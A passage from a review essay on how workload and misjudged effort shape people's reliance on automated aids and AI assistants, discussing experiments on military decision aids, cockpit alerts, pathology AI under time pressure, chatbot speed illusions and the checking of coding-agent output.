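| Third, 2 to 15 ships | 74% to 56% | 2.59 to 3.15 | Fell | 45% to 78% |
| Third, 15 to 28 ships | 56% to 49% | 3.15 to 3.23 | No significant change | 78% to 83% |

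The two smallest increases in load, judged by accuracy on the aided task, produced the two smallest changes in use. Weak manipulations are therefore a good explanation for at least some of the null results, but not a complete one. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in the second experiment and in the first step of the third, yet use rose by 11 points in the second experiment and by 33 in that step. The second experiment mixed the loads from trial to trial, whereas the third presented them in blocks. People may find it easier to notice or act on a change in load when it lasts for several trials.

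Patton also suggests that the first experiment made the wrong task harder. When letter matching got harder, participants may not have realised that the truck aid could help by letting them spend less time watching trucks and more time matching letters. The reason for using an aid is more obvious when the aided task itself gets harder.

But the experiments don't establish that the location of the load caused the difference. The first experiment also used a different aid, increased load by less, and had people choose once for a whole block. Patton recommends comparing both kinds of load within the same task. That experiment would also need to match the two increases in load, for example by how much each one lowers accuracy when people work without the aid.

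Unchanged self-confidence is also consistent with this pattern. In the first experiment, people got worse at dispatching trucks but remained about as confident that they could do it by hand. If people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves, these participants had no new reason to switch it on. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) raises the possibility that people make poor choices about when to use automation because they misjudge how difficult the task is. However, self-confidence cannot explain everything, because the number of ships still predicted use in the third experiment after Patton accounted for self-confidence.

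Another possibility is that load did not change which option was better. In the first experiment, someone who acted immediately on every alert and did nothing without one would have dispatched 13 of 15 trucks correctly, or 87%. People actually dispatched 63% correctly with easy letters and 57% with hard ones. If they mainly wanted accuracy, they should probably have used the aid in both conditions. The 40% to 45% who turned it down must have had other reasons, such as confidence in their own ability or a preference for working by hand, and those reasons need not weaken when the letters get harder. An experimenter is more likely to find an effect of load if the aid is slightly worse than manual work when people have little to do and clearly better when they are busy.

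The effort of switching probably kept Kirlik's crews from turning their autopilot on and off, but it doesn't explain Patton's results well. In Patton's first experiment people made one choice per block, and in the second they needed only to click a toggle during the first six moves of a trial. Switching effort may matter more when an aid offers several levels of automation. Patton reports that people tend to pick one level and keep it, but that those with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners.

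Because switching took so little effort, Patton's experiments mainly test whether busy people want an aid, not whether they find the time to set one up.

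## Whether busy people follow an always-on aid more and check it less

Workload should have its simplest effect on reliance when the aid is always on, because the aid takes no time to set up. The available experiments suggest that heavy workload can make people follow an aid more and check it less, but these two effects do not always occur together.

### Following an aid that people have reason to doubt

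A 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch is the usual source for the claim that busy people use an aid even when they distrust it. Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised, appears to describe the same experiment.

After half an hour of practice, forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets played a weapons director on a radar aircraft, who sends friendly aircraft against attackers. The software recommended moves, which participants could accept one at a time with a click or all at once with a menu command. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

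Daly divided the participants into four groups of ten. Two groups had a heavy load, with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces as the others. One group at each load read a warning that the enemy had attacked the software, and that tests showed its recommendations were about 15% less effective and reliable, but the software was the same for everyone. Daly recorded the share of recommendations that each person accepted, and afterwards asked about trust on a scale from 1 to 6.

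| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, no warning | 82% | 84% |
| Recommendations accepted, warning | 42% | 62% |
| Trust, no warning | 4.72 | 4.90 |
| Trust, warning | 3.54 | 3.38 |

Among people who had read the warning, the busy group accepted significantly more recommendations. Among those who had not, load made no detectable difference. Daly concluded that load weakens the connection between trust and use. But a significant difference in one pair of groups and none in the other does not establish that load had a larger effect on the people who had read the warning. A direct test of that, calculated from the reported averages and variation, gives a $p$ of about .055. Load reduced the warning's effect from 41 percentage points to 22, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 37 points.

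The effect of the warning on busy people is much clearer. Those who had read it accepted recommendations at a rate 22 points lower ($p$ ≈ .002). So even in the experiment that people cite for the claim, busy participants followed a doubtful aid less than a trusted one.

The effect of the warning may also have shrunk because the groups without a warning were already accepting almost as many recommendations as they could. Participants had limited time to click on each recommendation, and some recommendations may have looked plainly wrong. If these limits kept anyone from accepting more than about 85%, load could hardly have raised acceptance in those groups, even if it pushed everyone equally towards accepting.

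Busy people followed the doubted aid 20 points more often but did not trust it more. Daly suggests that busy people lose track of what is going on around them and may overlook signs of an attack. They probably did not simply forget the warning, because everyone who had read it confirmed afterwards that the scenario had indicated an attack, and the busy group trusted the aid as little as the others did. Still, a person can remember a warning when asked but not think of it during a fight.

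Saving effort is a simpler explanation. With ten recommendations on the screen, one menu command replaces at least 30 clicks, and the saving grows with the number of aircraft. If saving effort is the reason, the result may not extend to aids that only give an opinion, because with those aids, acting on the aid's answer takes as long as acting on one's own.

It is also doubtful that the busy group misused the aid. In Daly's design, the doubted aid is treated as 85% reliable, and a novice with half an hour of practice would probably do no better by hand. If so, the group with a light load made the larger mistake by refusing 58% of the recommendations. In a real attack, however, an enemy might choose the errors to do as much harm as possible, so an average reliability of 85% would understate the danger. Because the recommendations were equally good in all four groups, the experiment shows how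 people respond to their beliefs about an aid, not whether busy people accept more bad advice.

### Harder cases in the aided task

Load can also come from the cases the aid helps with. In *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) showed 24 pilots a cockpit traffic display of encounters between their own aircraft and another, and asked them to estimate where and when the two would come closest. A three-level alert indicated how far apart the aircraft would pass and was right in 83% of trials. Other pilots judged the same encounters without alerts.

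About half the pilots with alerts used them to improve their estimates of distance, and they did so more in difficult encounters. Their estimates improved when the alert was right and were no worse than the unaided pilots' when it was wrong. But pilots with alerts underestimated the time left until the closest approach.

This is weaker evidence about following than it seems, because Xu and colleagues inferred that pilots depended on the alerts from improvements in their estimates. An alert can hardly improve an estimate that is already good, so a pilot might give it equal weight in every encounter and still benefit only in the hard ones. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the pilots who benefited from the alerts did so when the problems were difficult, not when they were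 easy. Sorting pilots by whether they benefited also exaggerates the benefit, because some will have done well by chance.

More unusually, the alerts appeared to make pilots inspect the raw traffic data more closely, which may be why wrong alerts did no harm. A pilot who does this both follows the aid more and checks it more. The alerts seem to have directed pilots' attention to the encounter instead of replacing their judgement.

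Patton also cites McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) as evidence that people depend on an aid more as their work gets harder. Patton cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2022) and Monroe and Vangsness (2022) as evidence for the opposite, but doesn't describe either experiment.

The title of Tikhomirov and colleagues' paper suggests one way to reconcile the results, because it refers to a decline in the *efficiency* of aided detection as the task gets harder. Efficiency is how well the person and the aid perform together relative to the best they could do, so it can fall even if people follow the aid more. In the following invented example, the person either accepts the aid's answer without checking or decides alone.

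| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the person alone | 80% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Share of answers accepted from the aid | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the two together | 85% | 79.5% |
| Shortfall from always accepting | 5 points | 10.5 points |

The person follows the aid more in the hard cases, but not enough to make up for the drop in her own accuracy. Counting accepted answers would correctly show that difficulty made people follow the aid more, while measuring efficiency would correctly show that they used it less well. The problem in the hard cases would be that people followed the aid too little. This may not explain Monroe and Vangsness's result.

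### AI advice under a deadline

A deadline leaves less time for each case without adding cases or making them harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

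The AI was a working system with natural errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. To measure how far an expert moved towards it, Rosbach and colleagues used her first estimate $I$, the AI's estimate $A$ and her final estimate $F$:

$$w = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}.$$

The weight $w$ is 0 if her final estimate equals her first one and 1 if it equals the AI's.

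| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average weight on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned in line with a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The rise in weight was statistically significant ($p = .017$) but small. It may also have been sensible. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the best weight on the AI is

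$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2},$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_a$ are the typical sizes of the expert's and the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is as accurate as an expert without a countdown, so that the best weight is 0.50. The countdown made the experts' unaided errors about 13% larger. If the AI's errors stayed the same, the best weight would rise to about 0.56, and the experts' weight rose by the same six hundredths. The AI's actual accuracy may differ from this assumption, but the calculation shows that a larger weight under pressure is not in itself a sign of bias.

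The countdown may have raised $w$ by making the experts' estimates more erratic, without making them follow the AI more. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and she ignores it. If her second estimate happens to be 45%, the weight $w$ is 0.25, and if it happens to be 35%, the weight is 0.17. If her estimate shifts by 10 points instead of 5, the weights are 0.50 and 0.25.

Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to predict the expert's final estimate from her first estimate and the AI's. The coefficient for the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. This analysis has a similar weakness, because the AI's and the expert's estimates both depend on the real number of tumour cells. The AI's estimate would therefore help to predict her final estimate even if she never saw it, and would help more if her first estimate was hasty. A group that judged the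 images twice without AI would show how much of the effect comes from this.

The last two rows of the table cover the worst kind of following, in which experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Experts made such replacements in about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. With so few cases, though, the data are also compatible with the countdown raising or lowering that rate by about 4 percentage points.

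Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe. The average error in the overturned cases was 8 points larger with the countdown, but errors varied widely between cases. A simple test on the reported figures gives a $p$ of about .19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments with deadlines have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased dependence on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less when time was critical. A deadline leaves people less time to make their own judgement, which favours relying on the aid, but it can also leave them less time to read the advice. In the pathology experiment, the AI's percentage was next to the image and took almost no time to read. An aid whose advice takes longer to read might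 have less influence under the same deadline.

### Looking less at the aided task

If people save effort when their workload is high, they should also check the aid less. Patton reviewed three experiments that varied workload and recorded trust and either where people looked or how they checked the aid. The next table uses Patton's definitions of compliance and of reliance on silence.

| Experiment | Trust under heavier load | Looking or checking | Following |
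|---|---|---|---|
| Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) | Lower | Less time looking at the aided task | – |
| Zhang and Yang (2017) | No change | Less time looking at the aided task | No change in reliance on silence |
| Chien and colleagues (2019) | Higher | No difference in checking | More compliance, less reliance on silence |

In two of the three experiments, people spent less time looking at the aided task when they were busier. Higher trust cannot explain this, because trust stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other. An experimenter who treats less time looking as a sign of trust would therefore wrongly conclude that busier people trust the aid more.

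A drop in the time people spend looking at the aided task fits the checking rule, but a more demanding second task can cause the same drop without an aid. If the second task grows from 50% to 65% of a person's looking time, the other task's share has to fall from 50% to 35%. To find out whether people cut back on checking in particular, an experimenter would have to add the same load for people who do both tasks by hand and compare the two declines.

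People who look less at the aided task do not necessarily follow the aid more. Zhang and Yang's participants looked at the task less, but they did not rely on the aid more and performed no worse. They may have skipped only the least useful looks, or the added load may have been too light to make them give up anything important. Patton excluded another study because its extra load changed neither people's performance nor their workload ratings, so its null results were not evidence about the effects of load.

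Under heavy load, participants in Chien and colleagues' study acted on more of the aid's alerts but were less inclined to rely on it when it gave no alert. One might expect the opposite if alerts interrupt a busy person's other work, but complying may be easier in an experiment where responding to an alert takes only a click.

People's own accounts suggest that load can keep them from checking even when they suspect something is wrong. Daly describes a 2001 experiment by Fields that used a similar military simulation and let participants contact another source to verify suspicious information. Some said they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten they could. But Fields did not compare different loads, and people who saw no need to verify anything might give the same excuse.

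Workload ratings are less useful for this question than experiments that change the load. In the 2016 paper *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy. A computer map favoured one route and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who rated their workload higher trusted the map less ($p = .007$), but the ratings accounted for only about 5% of the differences in trust. The students' choices did not differ significantly with workload.

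The direction of cause is unclear, since students who distrusted the map may have worked harder to compare the two recommendations. Answers to the workload questions were also poorly consistent with one another. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have less capacity to judge whether an aid deserves trust. Another limitation is that following the map meant rejecting a person's advice. High workload gives an operator an added reason to accept an aid when her only alternative is to do the work herself, but these students did not have that reason.

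### Does load make people follow an aid whatever its reliability?

A test of this claim has to vary both load and the aid's reliability. Three of the experiments did so, although Daly varied only what people believed about the aid.

| Experiment | What differed between aids | What happened under heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Daly | Whether a briefing cast doubt on the aid | Doubt reduced following by 22 points, compared with 41 under light load |
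| Chien and colleagues | Reliability | Compliance was highest with the more reliable aid |
| Zhang and Yang | Reliability | Trust was about the same for all aids, as under light load |

None of these studies shows that load stops reliability from affecting whether people follow an aid. Daly's experiment suggests that load weakens the effect, but the evidence for this is borderline and the remaining effect is large. According to Patton, Chien and colleagues found the most compliance when both load and reliability were high, which would be unlikely if people ignored reliability. But people relied most on the aid's silence when both were low, so they did not always rely more on the better aid. Patton does not report whether load widened or narrowed the difference between good and bad aids.

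Zhang and Yang's experiment is the least informative of the three on this point. Reliability had no effect on trust even when people had little else to do, so the experiment could not test whether load removes that effect. The participants may not have noticed how the aids differed.

Some of the other experiments show whether people can tell good advice from bad in individual cases, as opposed to knowing an aid's average reliability. Xu and colleagues found that pilots benefited from correct alerts in difficult encounters and were not harmed by wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that poor AI estimates influenced experts less than good ones did, but still influenced them. Their main analyses do not compare this difference with and without the countdown, so they don't show whether time pressure made experts worse at recognising poor advice.

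Daly also attributes something close to the strong claim to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who worked on automated monitoring aids in the 1990s. In Daly's account, people verified less and used the aid more as verification became more demanding, however reliable the information was. But people have a reason to check less when checking is harder, whatever their workload, so this is not evidence about the effect of giving them more to do. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera's group, which notes that people also accept wrong advice when they have only one task, possibly because the advice is hard to verify.

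The evidence therefore does not support the claim that busy people rely on always-on aids regardless of how reliable they are. It is plausible that a heavier workload sometimes makes people follow an aid more, and that this effect is largest when they would otherwise reject much of its advice. People would then treat trusted and doubted aids more alike, but would still follow the trusted ones more. Some of this shift could be rational, because a busy person may do better to accept even mediocre advice than to leave the work undone.

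An experiment could settle much of this by varying the aid's actual reliability and including one aid that is clearly worse than manual work. It would also have to record checking separately from following, and make accepting the aid's answer take as long as entering one's own. If people varied as much as they did in Daly's experiment, about 80 participants in four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one Daly observed. Detecting a reduction half that size would require about 320 participants.

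## Whether people judge correctly the effort an aid saves

An operator choosing between an aid and manual work has to estimate how long each will take, how much checking the aid needs and how many errors will get past her. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that her estimates are accurate. Recent studies of AI assistants and agents suggest that people often estimate too high or too low.

### How a wrong estimate leads to misuse or disuse

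Under the earlier break-even rule, an aid is worth using when the time it saves, multiplied by the value of a second of attention, exceeds the extra loss from errors. The time saved is what the task takes by hand, minus the time spent instructing the aid and checking its result. The operator can only act on her estimates of these quantities. The table applies the rule to two invented aids, with a second of attention valued at 1. Each row gives her estimates.

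| | By hand | Instructing | Checking | Extra loss from errors | Gain she expects | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor aid, no mistake | 100 s | 40 s | 50 s | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Overlooks half the checking | 100 s | 40 s | 25 s | 20 | 15 | −10 |
| Thinks her checks catch every error | 100 s | 40 s | 50 s | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Overestimates manual work | 125 s | 40 s | 50 s | 20 | 15 | −10 |
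| Good aid, no mistake | 100 s | 15 s | 50 s | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Overestimates the checking | 100 s | 15 s | 75 s | 20 | −10 | 15 |
| Underestimates manual work | 80 s | 15 s | 50 s | 20 | −5 | 15 |

The three mistakes about the poor aid lead to misuse, and the two about the good aid lead to disuse.

Workload affects whether misjudging the effort an aid saves leads to a wrong decision. The poor aid saves 10 seconds, so it is worth using when the value of attention is above 2. Someone who overlooks half the checking thinks it saves 35 seconds and uses it whenever that value is above about 0.57. Between 0.57 and 2, she uses the aid when she shouldn't. Above 2, she is right to use it, though she still overestimates the time it saves.

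An aid that takes longer than manual work and also makes more errors is never worth using, however busy the operator is.

### Expected and actual savings on short tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take with and without help. The tasks included naming Olympic medallists and summarising an article. Another 836 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot.

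People expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. On average, they accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but working with the AI took 58 seconds longer than they predicted, which removed most of the expected saving. The AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no detectable difference on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, largely because its answers were long and hard to follow.

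The AI made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake this ease for speed. That is plausible, but the people who made the predictions had not just done the tasks, so any such confusion would have to come from earlier experience with AI.

This experiment recorded which method people said they would prefer, not which they chose when they had a task to do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three further studies by the same team that compared people's predictions with both their performance and their free choices.

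| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Reduction in effort (7-point scale) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 33% | 47% |
| Share of easy tasks done with AI | 20% | 38% |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on easy tasks the AI made people 10 seconds slower. Users spent almost all the time on their own work: 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 reading and using the answers. Writing prompts is setup work, like programming the autopilot in Kirlik's helicopter. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A faster model would hardly change these times, though clearer answers might.

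The gap between predicted and actual use is harder to interpret. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, and Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed a prompt as using it, including people who were curious or only wanted to confirm their own answer. The predictions and the choices also came from different people, so the data do not show whether those who overestimated the saving used the AI more.

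Another of the studies, with 592 participants, gives some evidence about how use and belief affect each other. Participants who had to do the first two tasks with AI later chose it for 44.5% of easy tasks, while those who had to do the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Using the AI therefore did not correct the mistake and may have made it worse. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia could explain the later choices. People may also stop considering the alternative, which *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* calls a *recognition error*.

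Some of this use may not have been a mistake. When people were randomly assigned to use the AI, it reduced their effort even though it saved little time. Someone who knowingly spends an extra 10 seconds to avoid thinking about a dull task has not misjudged anything.

### Savings on programming work

Programmers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them. In an early-2025 trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

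That result comes from older tools. In a later trial, METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Someone who formed an opinion of AI in early 2025 and never revised it could easily underestimate how much time it saves now.

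*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a controlled trial in which participants also underestimated their productivity gain. The programming task was narrow and well defined, and they estimated the gain at about 35% when it was larger. A person who makes this mistake will leave a useful aid off when the true saving outweighs the drawbacks of using it but the estimated saving does not.

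Surveys measure how much people believe they save, not whether they are right. In another METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR expects speed to overstate value, partly because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

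People may also use an AI assistant without believing that it saves much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with their coding assistant, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with a saving of 30 minutes a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was just 0.34.

Some programmers do notice the effort of checking. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of developers thought they spent less time on their work overall, but reviewing code was the only one of six activities for which the average rating showed no saving. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said AI had made the work harder because they were accountable for the result and so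 had to go through it line by line.

### Slower reactions without a higher workload rating

People may overlook an aid's other drawbacks because they do not feel like effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the students could question a chatbot on a second screen. They then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot.

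Throughout, the students did a *detection-response task*. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button on their thumb as soon as they felt it. People respond later or miss the vibration when the main task takes more of their attention.

Reaction times were 11.2% longer when students had the AI. The difference was 12.7% while they read the code and 6.9% during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. Ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly ($p = .18$), and neither did their scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

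White and colleagues suggest that the students had to manage the conversation with the AI as well as understand the code. They attribute the later slowing to a weaker grasp of the code. About a quarter of the students' comments described reading the AI's explanations in place of the code. Since the code stayed on the screen during the questions, these students may instead have slowed down because they were doing some of the reading they had put off. In either case, a person who judges the aid only by how easy it is to use would overlook the extra time needed later.

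The measure has several limits. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) reports that it can disturb the main task, and that the vibrating version overlaps with manual work because people both feel the signal and respond to it by touch. White and colleagues excluded periods when students were typing, which reduced the estimated effect from 13.5% to 11.2%, but handling a second screen could still have slowed responses. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) warns against using such a task as the main evidence of workload, especially when workload is low. Slower reactions can also mean people are more absorbed in the work, which is not necessarily bad.

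The statistics are another reason for caution. The main analysis apparently let students differ in their overall speed but not in how much the AI slowed them, which can make a result from 20 people look more certain than it is. The experiment also produced 8,048 reaction times but only about 120 workload ratings, so it was much less likely to detect a change in the ratings. The students gave these ratings after the questions, when they had already worked without the AI for a few minutes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI can take up attention, but weaker evidence that people fail to notice this.

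White and colleagues controlled access to the AI and the length of the code, and measured workload as an outcome. They did not give the students any other work that would have competed for their attention.

### Checks that find less than people think

People can know exactly how long they spend checking and still overestimate what the checks achieve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks each to 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function for them. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

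Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in their checking.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
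| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures therefore happened even though they had checked something. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately.

An operator who overestimates how many errors her checks catch will underestimate her losses from using an aid. Suppose the aid makes a hidden error in 10% of tasks and each uncaught error causes a loss of 200. If she believes her checks catch 90% of errors, she expects to lose an average of 2 per task. If they catch only 39%, the share that participants fixed, she loses about 12.

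Participants' high confidence may have been more reasonable than it looks. Half of the agent's solutions that initially passed the tests were defective, which is probably far more than participants had met in ordinary work. They may have judged their own checks correctly and overestimated the agent. But after the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and their average confidence after tasks with hidden defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better aimed, perhaps because of the feedback or practice.

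Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Better checking accounts for only part of the five-minute difference, which also includes the time spent on the repair. Some people also checked little on purpose. One participant explained that the tasks seemed unimportant, and several of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said they checked less when stakes were low or time was short. The experimenters varied the defects but not the workload, which they measured with a questionnaire, so the results cannot establish whether busier people check worse.

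### Estimating workload from outside

If operators judge their own capacity badly, a computer might estimate it for them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for cyber defence on a submarine, where the operator has to review an AI's explanations of alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices while tracking nearby vessels.

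Their system would infer workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high workload. The AI would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself and show the operator only the riskiest step of an explanation. If outside communications indicated that an attack was more likely, it would pass more alerts to the operator regardless of workload.

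Conklin and colleagues describe a design that they have not tested with participants. They did not vary or measure anyone's workload, and they have no data on which alerts operators would catch or miss. They call their main claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The design also measures task load, which is only one influence on how much attention an operator can spare. For example, an operator tracking 16 distant vessels may still have free time. Conklin and colleagues recognise that operators could start approving whatever the AI recommends, so they would keep a record of every hidden alert and regularly require people to review a sample.

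### Telling a wrong estimate from a high price of attention

A busy person may use a mediocre aid because she overestimates what it saves or because she correctly values the few seconds it does save, and her choice alone doesn't show which. Her willingness to pay for the aid doesn't settle the question either, since someone who overestimates the saving would also offer too much. The median worker in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR itself considers this weak evidence.

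Memory experiments have come closer to separating the two. In Ngai and Gilbert (2026), *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people had to remember where to move certain circles on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points per correct move, or set reminders and earn fewer. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should be indifferent when a reminder move earns 6 points. If she still chooses reminders at 4 points, she earns a third less than she would from memory.

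In such experiments, people typically underestimate their memory and use too many reminders. Ngai and Gilbert had some participants predict their performance in five practice trials and then told them how they had done. In two experiments, with 164 and 416 people, this made both their predictions and their use of reminders more accurate. Making predictions without feedback did not help. Wrong estimates were therefore part of the reason people used too many reminders.

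Mistaken beliefs about memory were not the whole cause of the excess reminders. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* reports an earlier experiment in which similar training improved people's estimates but did not change their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive measure and paid a bonus to the better-scoring half, which gave people a reason to put points before ease. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review, describes a group whom experimenters had made overconfident about their memory. If beliefs alone drove the choice, this group should have set too few reminders, but it still set too many. People may have wanted to save effort, which is a mistake only if they cared more about the points.

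A similar experiment with an AI assistant could give people accurate feedback on the time it saves them and, separately, change how much they earn from a second task. The experiment should include one assistant that saves a little time but makes some errors, and another that takes longer to use than doing the task by hand. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why people use the aid | Use of the time-saving aid after feedback | Use of the slower aid when the second task pays more |
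|---|---|---|
| They overestimate the saving | Falls | Rises |
| They estimate correctly, but their attention is valuable | No change | Stays near zero |
| They want to avoid mental effort | No change | Falls |
| Habit | Little change | Little change |

An aid that makes a task take longer provides the clearest test of whether people judge its savings correctly. People who understand that it is slower have even less reason to use it when they are busy, so if higher pay for other work makes people use it more, they must be wrong about what it saves. The experimenter would need to time each participant with and without the aid, because an assistant that saves time for the average person can slow down someone who types slowly.
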